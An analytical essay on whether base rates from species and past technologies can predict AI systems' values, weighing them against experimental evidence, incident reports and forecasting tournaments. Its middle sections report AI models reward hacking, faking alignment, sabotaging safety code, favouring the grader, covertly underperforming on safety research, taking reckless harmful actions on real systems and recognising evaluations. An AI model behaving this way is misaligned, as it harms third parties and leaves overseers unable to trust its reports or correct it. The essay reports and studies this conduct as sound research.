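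Systems selected for the same behaviour can have different values. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models human and AI populations that affect each other's growth. It defines alignment by behaviour and its effects on reproduction, and leaves out internal objectives. This is sensible in a model of selection, because selection can act only on what a system does. But a system that preserves itself because its owner would otherwise lose money has different values from one that preserves itself whatever its owner wants, and the two would act differently once the owner's interests changed. The model also leaves out the companies that decide which systems to deploy, as the paper acknowledges.

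In discussing how close feral selection is, Müller and colleagues cite two recent experiments in which language models copied themselves, in one case after breaking into other computers. They present this only as something that could let evolution begin. An evolving population would also need heritable differences and repeated rounds of copying in which some variants did better than others. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem conditions until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system in which a model operates as well as the model itself. A model with no way to copy itself could still be part of an evolving population if the software around it copied and modified agents automatically.

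## Direct evidence from trained AI systems

Researchers can train versions of an AI model that differ in a single respect and compare how they behave, but nobody can run a comparable experiment on human evolution. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that such direct evidence should overwhelm anything inferred from a broad class. Whether it does depends on how well an experiment can separate a model's values from its behaviour, because developers mostly want to know what the model would do in situations nobody has tried.

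*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lauro Langosco and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that was rewarded for reaching a coin in a simple video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the program often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. Its behaviour in training had been equally consistent with seeking the coin and with running to the right, and only a new situation showed which it had learned.

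### Experiments that change the training

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering a programming request with insecure code without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about people or AI. The retrained model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also told users that AI should enslave humans, and gave some of them harmful advice. It gave such answers to eight open-ended questions about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did.

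Retraining might have damaged the model, so the researchers trained two others for comparison. One learned from secure code, and the other from the same insecure code, except that the user asked for it to teach a class on computer security. Neither became hostile. Since the class version contained identical code, the apparent intention behind the code must have made the difference. The 20 percent figure covers eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected, so it isn't a rate for conversations in general. But a narrow change altered answers on unrelated subjects, which suggests that some common tendency lies behind them.

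In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* examined whether a model could pick up something similar from ordinary training, without the examples of bad behaviour that Betley and colleagues had written. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for instance by making a program report success instead of fixing it. The researchers gave a model documents about such tricks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks they knew were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to do worse on tests of other misbehaviour. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about pretending to share theirs. When they gave it work on their own safety research code, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

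In another version of the training, the instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. Because the two versions rewarded the same conduct but produced different tendencies, the result supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that rewarding a behaviour doesn't determine the wants behind it. It also shows that developers can influence those wants with a sentence of explanation, and natural selection has no equivalent.

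The text used to pretrain a model can also affect its behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared language models trained from scratch on collections of text that portrayed AI differently. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems lowered a score for misaligned behaviour from 45 to 9 percent, while average performance on seven tests of ability fell by at most 4 percentage points. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. But the experiment measured the effect of something that operates in machine training and not in natural selection, so counting species could not have revealed it.

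Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, came closest to testing a motive directly. They wanted to know whether a model does what its developers want or what it believes its grader (whatever assigns the score) will reward. Reading the model's written reasoning isn't enough to tell, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down. Telling the model what the grader rewards isn't enough either, because the model may not believe it.

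So they changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward a certain style of Python code, A, and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style, B. A second copy read the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (share of A when the grader prefers A and the leadership B) − (share of A when the grader prefers B and the leadership A).

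A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero. A model that used style A 80 percent of the time in the first copy and 30 percent in the second would have a gap of 50 points in the grader's favour. Subtracting one rate from the other removes the effect of merely having read a lot about style A, which would make a model use it more often in both copies.

The researchers applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed near zero. The late version's honesty also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that the task required, and whether it kept the promise varied with what it thought would earn a reward. As a check, the researchers measured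 a model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat. Its gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These results make human learning look like a less reliable guide than Pope suggested. In his reward-button example, people put their relatives before the reward signal, whereas the late version of o3 leaned towards the signal. Højmark and colleagues can't say whether the model valued approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. A released model would also have gone through safety training that this one lacked. But they could observe the tendency strengthening over a single training run, which nobody can do for the values of early humans.

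### Incidents and everyday work

Experiments of this kind show what training can cause, but they provide little evidence about how models behave when nobody is studying their motives. Two reports from the autumn of 2026 provide some evidence about that behavior.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the models connected. In July, Anthropic's explanation for the first three cases was that the models seemed to believe their targets were part of the simulation. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September because it relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

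In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and other people's computers installed it. The model wrote repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's researchers restarted it from points partway through the record and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the setting was real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but continued much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed single pieces of the evidence, without the preceding work, to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task, and that it was reckless about harm.

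Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it lacked permission. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it worked out that the system was real, although in most reruns it carried on. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise in any of the four cases, and no attempt to hide what the model had done.

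When a new species drives another extinct, almost no evidence remains of what the newcomer wanted. In this case, the investigators could change what the model saw and check whether its behavior changed, which let them partly distinguish a false belief from indifference to harm. As far as anyone could find, the model was trying to finish its exercise and gave too little weight to the people its actions could harm, which is closer to the orangutans' situation than to a war.

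How often models behave like this is much harder to say. The first three incidents involved six of the roughly 141,000 runs in which Anthropic first thought that a model could have reached the internet, or about 1 in 23,500. A later scan of 481 million records of many kinds found all four incidents, involving seven runs, and nothing else as severe, a rate of about 1 in 69 million. When researchers built an exercise resembling the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. All three figures are correct. They differ because the scan covered mostly situations with no temptation, while the exercise covered only situations built around one. A forecaster who uses base rates from AI systems instead of species therefore still has a reference class problem.

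In November 2026, OpenAI reported that when its researchers used GPT-6 Astra for safety research, the model kept abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026), OpenAI then prepared pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, changing only the names, comments and documentation so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and 16 percent in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

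OpenAI tried to find the motive by leaving out records of various kinds and measuring the gap again.

| Records left out | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Open refusals | 5 points |
| Also those where the model's reasoning states a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also those where the reasoning contains even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

The last row suggests, but can't prove, that the model underperformed because it had scruples about the work. That explanation is plausible because some of this research involves teaching models to evade monitoring, and an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. But tasks that prompt doubts are probably also the ones that look most like attacks, so leaving them out removes the cases where any motive would have had the most effect.

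Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026) collects other researchers' reactions. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, thought that safety research resembles what models learn to refuse, but not closely enough to trigger an open refusal. In reply to a similar suggestion, Neel Nanda said that an aligned model would simply say it didn't want to help. Both can be right, because well-meant reluctance can lead to covert behavior that no developer intended. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation and found no sign of a strategy to obstruct safety research, though it can't rule out motives that the model never wrote down.

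A model that is merely squeamish should work normally on safety projects that involve nothing resembling an attack, while a model that opposed oversight should do badly on those too. Mowshowitz quotes a MIRI employee who makes educational videos about AI risk and says that Astra inserts mistakes into them but not into his work for a youth arts charity. The videos contain no attacks, so his report, if accurate, would be evidence against squeamishness. However, it is one person's impression, and he says he has negative feelings about OpenAI. Paired tasks like OpenAI's could test his claim.

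### Imitation or values

Boudry would say that these models have no motives to discover. He argues that in biology, deception benefits the deceiver or its genes, and its success affects how common those genes become. A language model in use has no such stake, so it can only produce the appearance of deception, just as a chatbot that professes undying love produces only the appearance of romance. He cites Séb Krier of Google, who objects to the assumption that AI capabilities must come "packaged as a unitary entity with drives of its own". The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, replied to Krier that developers talk about the motivations of AI systems because it is "useful and predictive".

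If a goal requires a stake in one's own survival, Boudry is right that current models have shown no goals. But a system's behavior can be predictable without such a stake. Anyone can predict that the chess engine Stockfish will play to win, though it has no stake in winning. Imitating a harmful act can also cause the same harm as the act itself. Boudry accepts that imitated deception could be worrying, so the practical disagreement is about how coherent and lasting the imitated tendencies are.

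*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which OpenAI researchers published in 2025, suggests that imitation can produce a general tendency. The researchers examined models with the kind of broad misbehaviour that Betley and colleagues had found, and identified an internal pattern that, in ordinary text, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. When they strengthened this pattern in a normal model, it began to misbehave. So the misbehaving models were probably imitating villains, as Boudry would expect, but the imitation still predicted their answers to unrelated questions. The tendency was also shallow, because training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour, whereas no such training could remove a dog's hunger.

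Other findings suggest that tendencies depend on the setting. After ordinary safety training, Anthropic's cheating model behaved well in conversation but continued to misbehave on longer tasks it carried out alone. Similarly, a person who never lies to friends may lie on a tax return. Asking whether a model has dangerous values is therefore too coarse. A researcher can ask over what range of situations a given tendency holds, and that range may be wide for recklessness and narrow for hostility.

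Boudry also quotes the computer scientist Jerry Kaplan, who sees no reason to think that a superintelligent AI would do anything but sit and wait for input. This describes a chatbot between questions better than it describes the runs that Anthropic investigated, in which models worked on a single exercise for between 10 and 34 hours. One reader of Boudry's essay expects agents to have a coherent identity and lasting goals soon, because they can manage increasingly long tasks. Longer tasks give whatever tendencies a model has more time to affect the world, though they don't by themselves create an instinct for self-preservation.

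On either view, the frequency of selfish drives among animal species can't justify a probability about the values of AI systems. If models only imitate, they lack the drives being counted. If they have tendencies that deserve to be called values, researchers learned this by studying models, and their findings don't depend on what proportion of animals are selfish.

### How far the evidence moves a prior

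In odds, Bayes' rule for updating a prior takes a simple form:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose that one forecaster discounts animals heavily and starts with a 10 percent probability that a certain model has some dangerous tendency. Another relies on species and starts at 50 percent. Odds of 1 to 9, multiplied by a ratio of 20, become 20 to 9, or 69 percent.

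| Likelihood ratio | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 69% | 95% |
| 2 | 18% | 67% |
| 1/5 | 2.2% | 17% |
| 1/20 | 0.6% | 4.8% |

With a ratio of 20 or 1/20, the direction of the evidence matters more than the forecaster's starting probability. Unfavorable evidence raises the optimist's probability well above where the pessimist started, and favorable evidence lowers the pessimist's below where the optimist started. With a ratio of 2, the forecasters still disagree about as much as before. Their odds remain nine times apart in every row because the rule multiplies both by the same number. It would take a ratio of 171 to bring the optimist to 95 percent as well.

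The ratio also depends on the hypothesis. The edited reruns are strong evidence that Mythos 5 tends to press on with a task despite signs of real harm, because a careful model would very probably have stopped once the signs became clearer. But the incident was roughly as likely whether or not Mythos 5 wants power for itself, and the absence of concealment and of any side project might push that ratio slightly below 1. The investigation could therefore largely replace a prior about recklessness while barely changing a prior about power-seeking.

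Reassuring test results are weaker evidence when a model may have recognised the test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment with Apollo Research on covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information. After the researchers trained o3 to read and reason about a set of rules against such conduct, its rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent, and o4-mini's fell from 8.7 to 0.3 percent. But OpenAI warned that the models might also have become better at noticing evaluations. According to the newsletter Transformer, a later model, GPT-6 Astra, mentioned being under evaluation much more often than its predecessor, and Apollo concluded that this made its tests of the model less informative.

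A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can cost. Suppose that a model without the dangerous tendency always passes a test, and that a model with it passes only 5 percent of the time. A single pass then has a ratio of 1/20, and a second independent pass would bring it to 1/400. Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a dangerous model recognises every test and behaves well throughout. The probability that it passes n tests becomes

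0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05ⁿ.

For one test this is 0.24, so the ratio is about 1/4, and for a hundred tests it is 0.2, so the ratio is 1/5. The pessimist who started at 50 percent can't get below 17 percent, no matter how many tests of this kind the developers run. To lower the probability further, the developers would need evidence that doesn't depend on fooling the model, such as a better understanding of its internal workings.

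An outside review of Anthropic's safety case reached a similar conclusion about real methods. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but removed nothing.

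Priors therefore matter more than the number of experiments might suggest. If the methods would have produced a similar report about a somewhat more dangerous model, the report's likelihood ratio is fairly close to 1, and forecasters who disagreed before reading it should still disagree afterwards. This doesn't justify taking the prior from biological species, because a forecaster could instead start from the behaviour of earlier AI systems.

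### From today's models to their successors

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly from experience with previous models, that severe misalignment across many situations is unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the company's newest ones. This outside view uses earlier AI systems as its reference class, which is far better than using mammals. The report notes as a limitation that models' capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

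Tendencies can change a good deal from one recent model to the next. Astra had a gap of six points where Sol had essentially none, and Astra's gap had grown from almost nothing during its reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. The odds differ by a factor of about nine, although one company built all three models within months of one another. This factor is similar to the typical factor of about eight between kinds of process, such as natural selection and machine training, in the two-level model with τ at 1.5.

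That comparison probably overstates the usual difference, because researchers designed the exercise around a failure of Mythos 5, which also did unusually badly on related tests. Anthropic found that adding training environments aimed at alignment reduced biased reasoning, which may explain some of the newer models' improvement. Still, forecasts of the newer models based on Mythos 5 would have been far too pessimistic, and a forecast of Astra based on Sol would have been too optimistic.

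Models also have something like a family tree, so thirty models aren't thirty independent cases. If the correlation between each pair is 0.5, their effective sample size is 30 / 15.5, or about 1.9. This matters for claims about AI systems in general, including those with unfamiliar designs. It matters much less for a forecast about the next model in the same line, because shared ancestry makes the earlier models informative. Gómez and colleagues used the human family tree in the same way.

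Developers can measure the error in forecasts about new AI systems that are based on earlier ones, whereas biologists have only one instance of natural selection to study. Before each release, developers could use only the record of earlier models to predict how often the new one will cheat, deceive or take reckless action, then compare the prediction with the result. After a dozen releases, they would have an estimate of the variance between successive models, which no survey of animals could provide. The estimate would be most reliable for models that differ only slightly from their predecessors.

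A superhuman system would be much more capable than the models tested, which weakens the evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues accepted that the risk was low mainly because the models couldn't do enough, and that reason weakens as models improve. A more capable system would also probably be better at recognising tests, which would raise the 20 percent in the earlier calculation. Some findings should carry over better than others. If reinforcement learning strengthens attention to the grader because graders decide which behaviour training reinforces, it will do the same in a larger model trained the same way. The low rate of sabotage is much weaker evidence about a model capable of getting away with it, because the tested models were not.

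## How well forecasters do with base rates in unprecedented cases

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a curriculum on judgment and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long a complete draft would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had needed from the same point. The expert, whose own estimate had been at most 30 months, said that about 40 percent had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished some eight years later.

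*Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints this story from *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, the 1993 paper in which Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued for the outside view. They reviewed psychological research and concluded that people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. The story itself proves little, and Kahneman later wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that the close match was "surely a fluke". He also wrote that the outside view gives a rough indication if the reference class is properly chosen.

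Experiments provide firmer evidence. The psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their Christmas shopping. Students who first pictured how, where and when they would do it expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while a comparison group expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, so picturing the details had made the forecast worse. A developer who imagines in detail how each safeguard will work could make the same mistake, and so could a pessimist who imagines each step of a disaster.

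Planners of large projects now routinely use the outside view. Collins reports in *The outside view* that planners typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51 percent, and that a database of past projects informed decisions about Edinburgh's tram and London's Crossrail. Both projects still opened years late. Unlike anyone forecasting the values of a superhuman AI system, the planners had many finished projects to compare with, and they eventually learned how wrong their forecasts were.

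### What Tetlock measured

According to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), the psychologist Philip Tetlock became interested in forecasting in the 1980s because eminent analysts disagreed so deeply about how the cold war was going. He collected experts' predictions about politics and economics and waited to see which came true. In Harford's summary of Tetlock's 2005 book, the experts did no better than random guessing.

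Tetlock later identified a small group of people, whom he called superforecasters, who did much better. Barbara Mellers and colleagues measured the difference in 2015. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but a forecast made in 2022 about the year 2100 extends about 95 times as far as 300 days. Superforecasters also differ from other people in more than their use of base rates, so their success doesn't show how much the base rates contributed.

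The type of question matters as well as the horizon. ForecastBench, a test run by Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute, has two types. Dataset questions come from regularly updated statistics, such as share prices, and forecasters can often answer them by looking up how frequently something has happened. Market questions come from prediction sites and more often concern one-off events, such as whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, and that by July one system ranked above them on market questions.

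Good forecasters, human or AI, can handle some unprecedented events. But these are new combinations of familiar events, such as elections and ceasefires, and the outcome is usually known within months. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* said that researchers still need to learn how quickly this success fades on less traditional questions. In the institute's tests about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, a category that includes "If a company builds a superhuman system, will it be misaligned?"

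### The 2022 tournament

The institute asked forecasters about the much more distant future in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, revised them and wrote down their reasons. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations.

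The organisers could not score the forecasts for 2100 against the outcome, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will forecast. Those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. However, the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another. Many of them had discussed forecasts together for years, so their scores may reflect only how well they knew their colleagues.

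Superforecasters and AI experts estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the population below 5,000 by 2100. The median was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts. Four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if they were looking for confirmation on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

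Base rates worked well on some of the other questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that centuries of records put the chance of a natural plague large enough for the tournament's question at roughly 25 percent per century, and that both groups gave sensible answers. No comparable record existed for AI extinction, so the teams used records of other things. Some pointed out how rarely anything has killed a large share of humanity, and others pointed out that AI researchers had often promised too much. More worried participants cited the recent speed of AI progress. One team used animals to argue for a *lower* risk, reasoning that an AI system would be no more likely to hunt down people in remote places than to exterminate the world's raccoons.

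Without an agreed record, the wording of a question can have an enormous effect. In a survey of the public connected with the tournament, the median probability of human extinction was 5 percent in one version and 1 in 15 million in another, which showed different example probabilities and asked for odds. The background material on AI risk given to tournament participants listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5 percent, and some of the experts may have stayed close to that number. The experts were also an unusual sample, since 42 percent of them had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement long concerned about AI, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

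### The questions that have been answered

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
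| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. All four results depend on the same general improvement in language models, so they may amount to only one observation, in which case the evidence favours the experts' view of AI progress by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the results were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the columns, and the evidence would favour that view by about 65 to 1.

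Even a ratio of 65 would be about how fast AI improves, not what AI systems will want. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimate of any long-term risk. Accuracy on these questions therefore doesn't show whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

These results also don't show that expecting rapid change is generally wise. The experts expected faster change in green technology than the superforecasters did, and were further off. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50.

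Some of the results favor base rates. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, while the best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18.

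A commenter quoted in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* objects that, in the best-known evidence that superforecasters outperform experts, the two groups' forecasts were combined by different methods. If the choice of method can matter more than the choice of people, some of the superforecasters' apparent advantage may have come from how their forecasts were combined.

Forecasts over shorter periods have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median forecasts with the results. The forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the actual best score was 40.7 percent. The forecast for Cybench, a test of computer security skills, was 20 points too low. People can extend a trend by a year fairly well, even in AI. This helps them forecast the next model, but it helps much less with a system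 that differs greatly from anything in the trend.

### Where each side starts

The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports both groups' estimates of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover. After eight weeks, the worried group's median had fallen from 25 to 20 percent and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

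Both groups used something like a base rate. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the record of species, in particular the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The groups largely agreed about whether powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the worried group 88 percent, that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100.

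A forecaster who averages the rates from several reference classes, using Freitas-Groff's fifty-year figure of 6.69 percent for species, can reach the sceptics' 0.12 percent only by giving species a weight of less than 2 percent, even if every other class has a rate of zero. The sceptics could defend so low a weight by appealing to timing. Their median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, so they may have thought that the comparison with mammoths would become relevant only after 2100. The worried group's median date was 2045, but their 20 percent is about three times the species figure, so they must have relied on the record of humans alone or on arguments unrelated to species.

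Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might reduce the disagreement between the groups. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. Most of the disagreement therefore concerned things that neither group expected to observe soon.

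More recent surveys show superforecasters moving towards the experts, at least on the importance of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is 8 and the rise of humans is 10. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, halving the gap between them.

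The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 about a different outcome, an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years. The median expert gave this a 2 percent chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and a 10 percent chance if it is rapid. The median for a catastrophe of that size from any cause was 15 percent, given rapid progress.

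The historical rate implies almost the same total. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* puts the base rate of events that kill 10 percent of humanity at 0.2 percent per year since 1500. Over the 74 years to 2100, that is 1 − 0.998⁷⁴, or about 14 percent. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because the typical expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI, which contributed nothing to the historical rate. The historical rate is also very uncertain, since 0.2 percent per year since 1500 amounts to about one event.

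### Objections to the outside view

Yudkowsky has criticised the outside view as a way of stopping conversations. As Freitas-Groff describes the objection, defenders of a base rate can say that the outside view works even when it feels wrong, and then dismiss every counterargument as a feeling. Freitas-Groff answers that the conversation should begin with a base rate, and that intuitive arguments should then change the estimate.

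After Daniel Kahneman heard how long other curriculum teams had taken, he asked an expert on his own team whether anything made it better than those. The expert couldn't think of anything, and added that the team's resources and potential were slightly below average. The base rate was convincing because the expert had looked for a relevant difference and found none. AI systems differ from mammals in many ways, so the base rate from species can't settle the question in the same way.

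The term "outside view" has also become vague. LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* and EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* both note that people now use it for more than forecasting from similar past cases. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, proposed dropping the term and naming the specific method instead. This seems sensible, because someone who says AI is safe on the outside view might mean that few past technologies caused disasters, that most experts aren't worried, or that predictions of doom are usually wrong. The tournament's two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the trend will continue", both count as outside views in the loose sense, but they give very different forecasts for AI.

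Critics also complain that each side picks the reference class that suits it, as the two groups did in 2023, and they call this reference class tennis. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of rates suggests a reasonable range, and that the exercise shows which classes a person has to rely on to get a high or low number. The last reply is the strongest. The second is weaker because the spread depends on which classes somebody thought to collect, so a forecaster who left out species would get a narrower and lower range without having learned anything about AI.

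Some sceptics think the main problem is that people who worry about AI answer every reassuring comparison by saying that AI is different. When told that people have controlled other people for thousands of years, they reply that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. When told that shortages of computing power slow AI research today, they reply that a clever enough system would find a way round them. If a future system can differ in whatever way the argument requires, no past case or present system can count against the argument. The sceptics add that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with full archives, so predictions about an unprecedented machine deserve little confidence when they rest on reasoning alone.

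This is a fair criticism of anyone who rejects the record of past technologies as irrelevant but still cites the extinction of the mammoths, because a machine is at least as different from a human hunter as from a steam engine. The sceptics' example also weakens the species record as evidence, because researchers still disagree about how many of the large mammals humans killed off.

The claim that "AI is different" is sometimes true. Electricity and television didn't automate all intellectual work, but it would be a mistake to infer that AI can't. The claim becomes testable when somebody says which difference matters and what we should observe as a result. The worried group in 2023 made their view at least partly testable by accepting that they should become less worried if evaluators still hadn't found dangerous abilities by 2030.

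### What a forecaster should disclose

A probability given without reasons is hard for other people to challenge. Even long written explanations may not help much. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* describes the 2023 project as having a lot of "vertically stacked arguments". A forecaster who uses base rates can do better by listing the reference classes she considered, the rate in each, and how much weight she gave each and why.

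The table does this for two imaginary forecasters, using Freitas-Groff's rates for a fifty-year period. The weights are invented.

| Reference class | Rate | Weight, first forecaster | Weight, second forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | 6.69% | 50% | 5% |
| Threatening inventions | 3.94% | 20% | 10% |
| Serious product defects | 2.29% | 5% | 5% |
| Current AI systems | 0.072% | 5% | 5% |
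| Other alleged extinction threats | 0.005% | 20% | 75% |
| Weighted average | | 4.3% | 0.9% |

The first forecaster might say that species are the only reference class in which one capable agent met another. The second might say that most alleged threats to humanity have turned out to be remote, and that animals are too unlike machines to deserve much weight. Their averages differ by 3.4 percentage points, and the weight on species accounts for 3 of those points. They should therefore discuss whether species are a good comparison rather than spend time arguing about product recalls.

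They should also disclose how they got each rate. No invention has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff starts from half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary survival, which makes the estimated rate

0.5 / (n + 1)

after n inventions that seemed threatening but didn't cause extinction. With 7 broad categories of invention, this is about 6 percent, and with 81 separate inventions, it is about 0.6 percent. These are roughly the ends of his range. The tenfold difference comes entirely from how finely he divides the inventions.

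Finally, a forecaster needs to say which outcome she is estimating, because none of the rates in the table measures values. Suppose the first forecaster uses her 4.3 percent to estimate how likely an AI system is to have dangerous values, and assumes that only a system with such values would cause extinction. If she thinks such a system has a one in five chance of causing extinction, her estimate for dangerous values is about 21 percent. If she thinks the chance is one in twenty, her estimate is about 85 percent.
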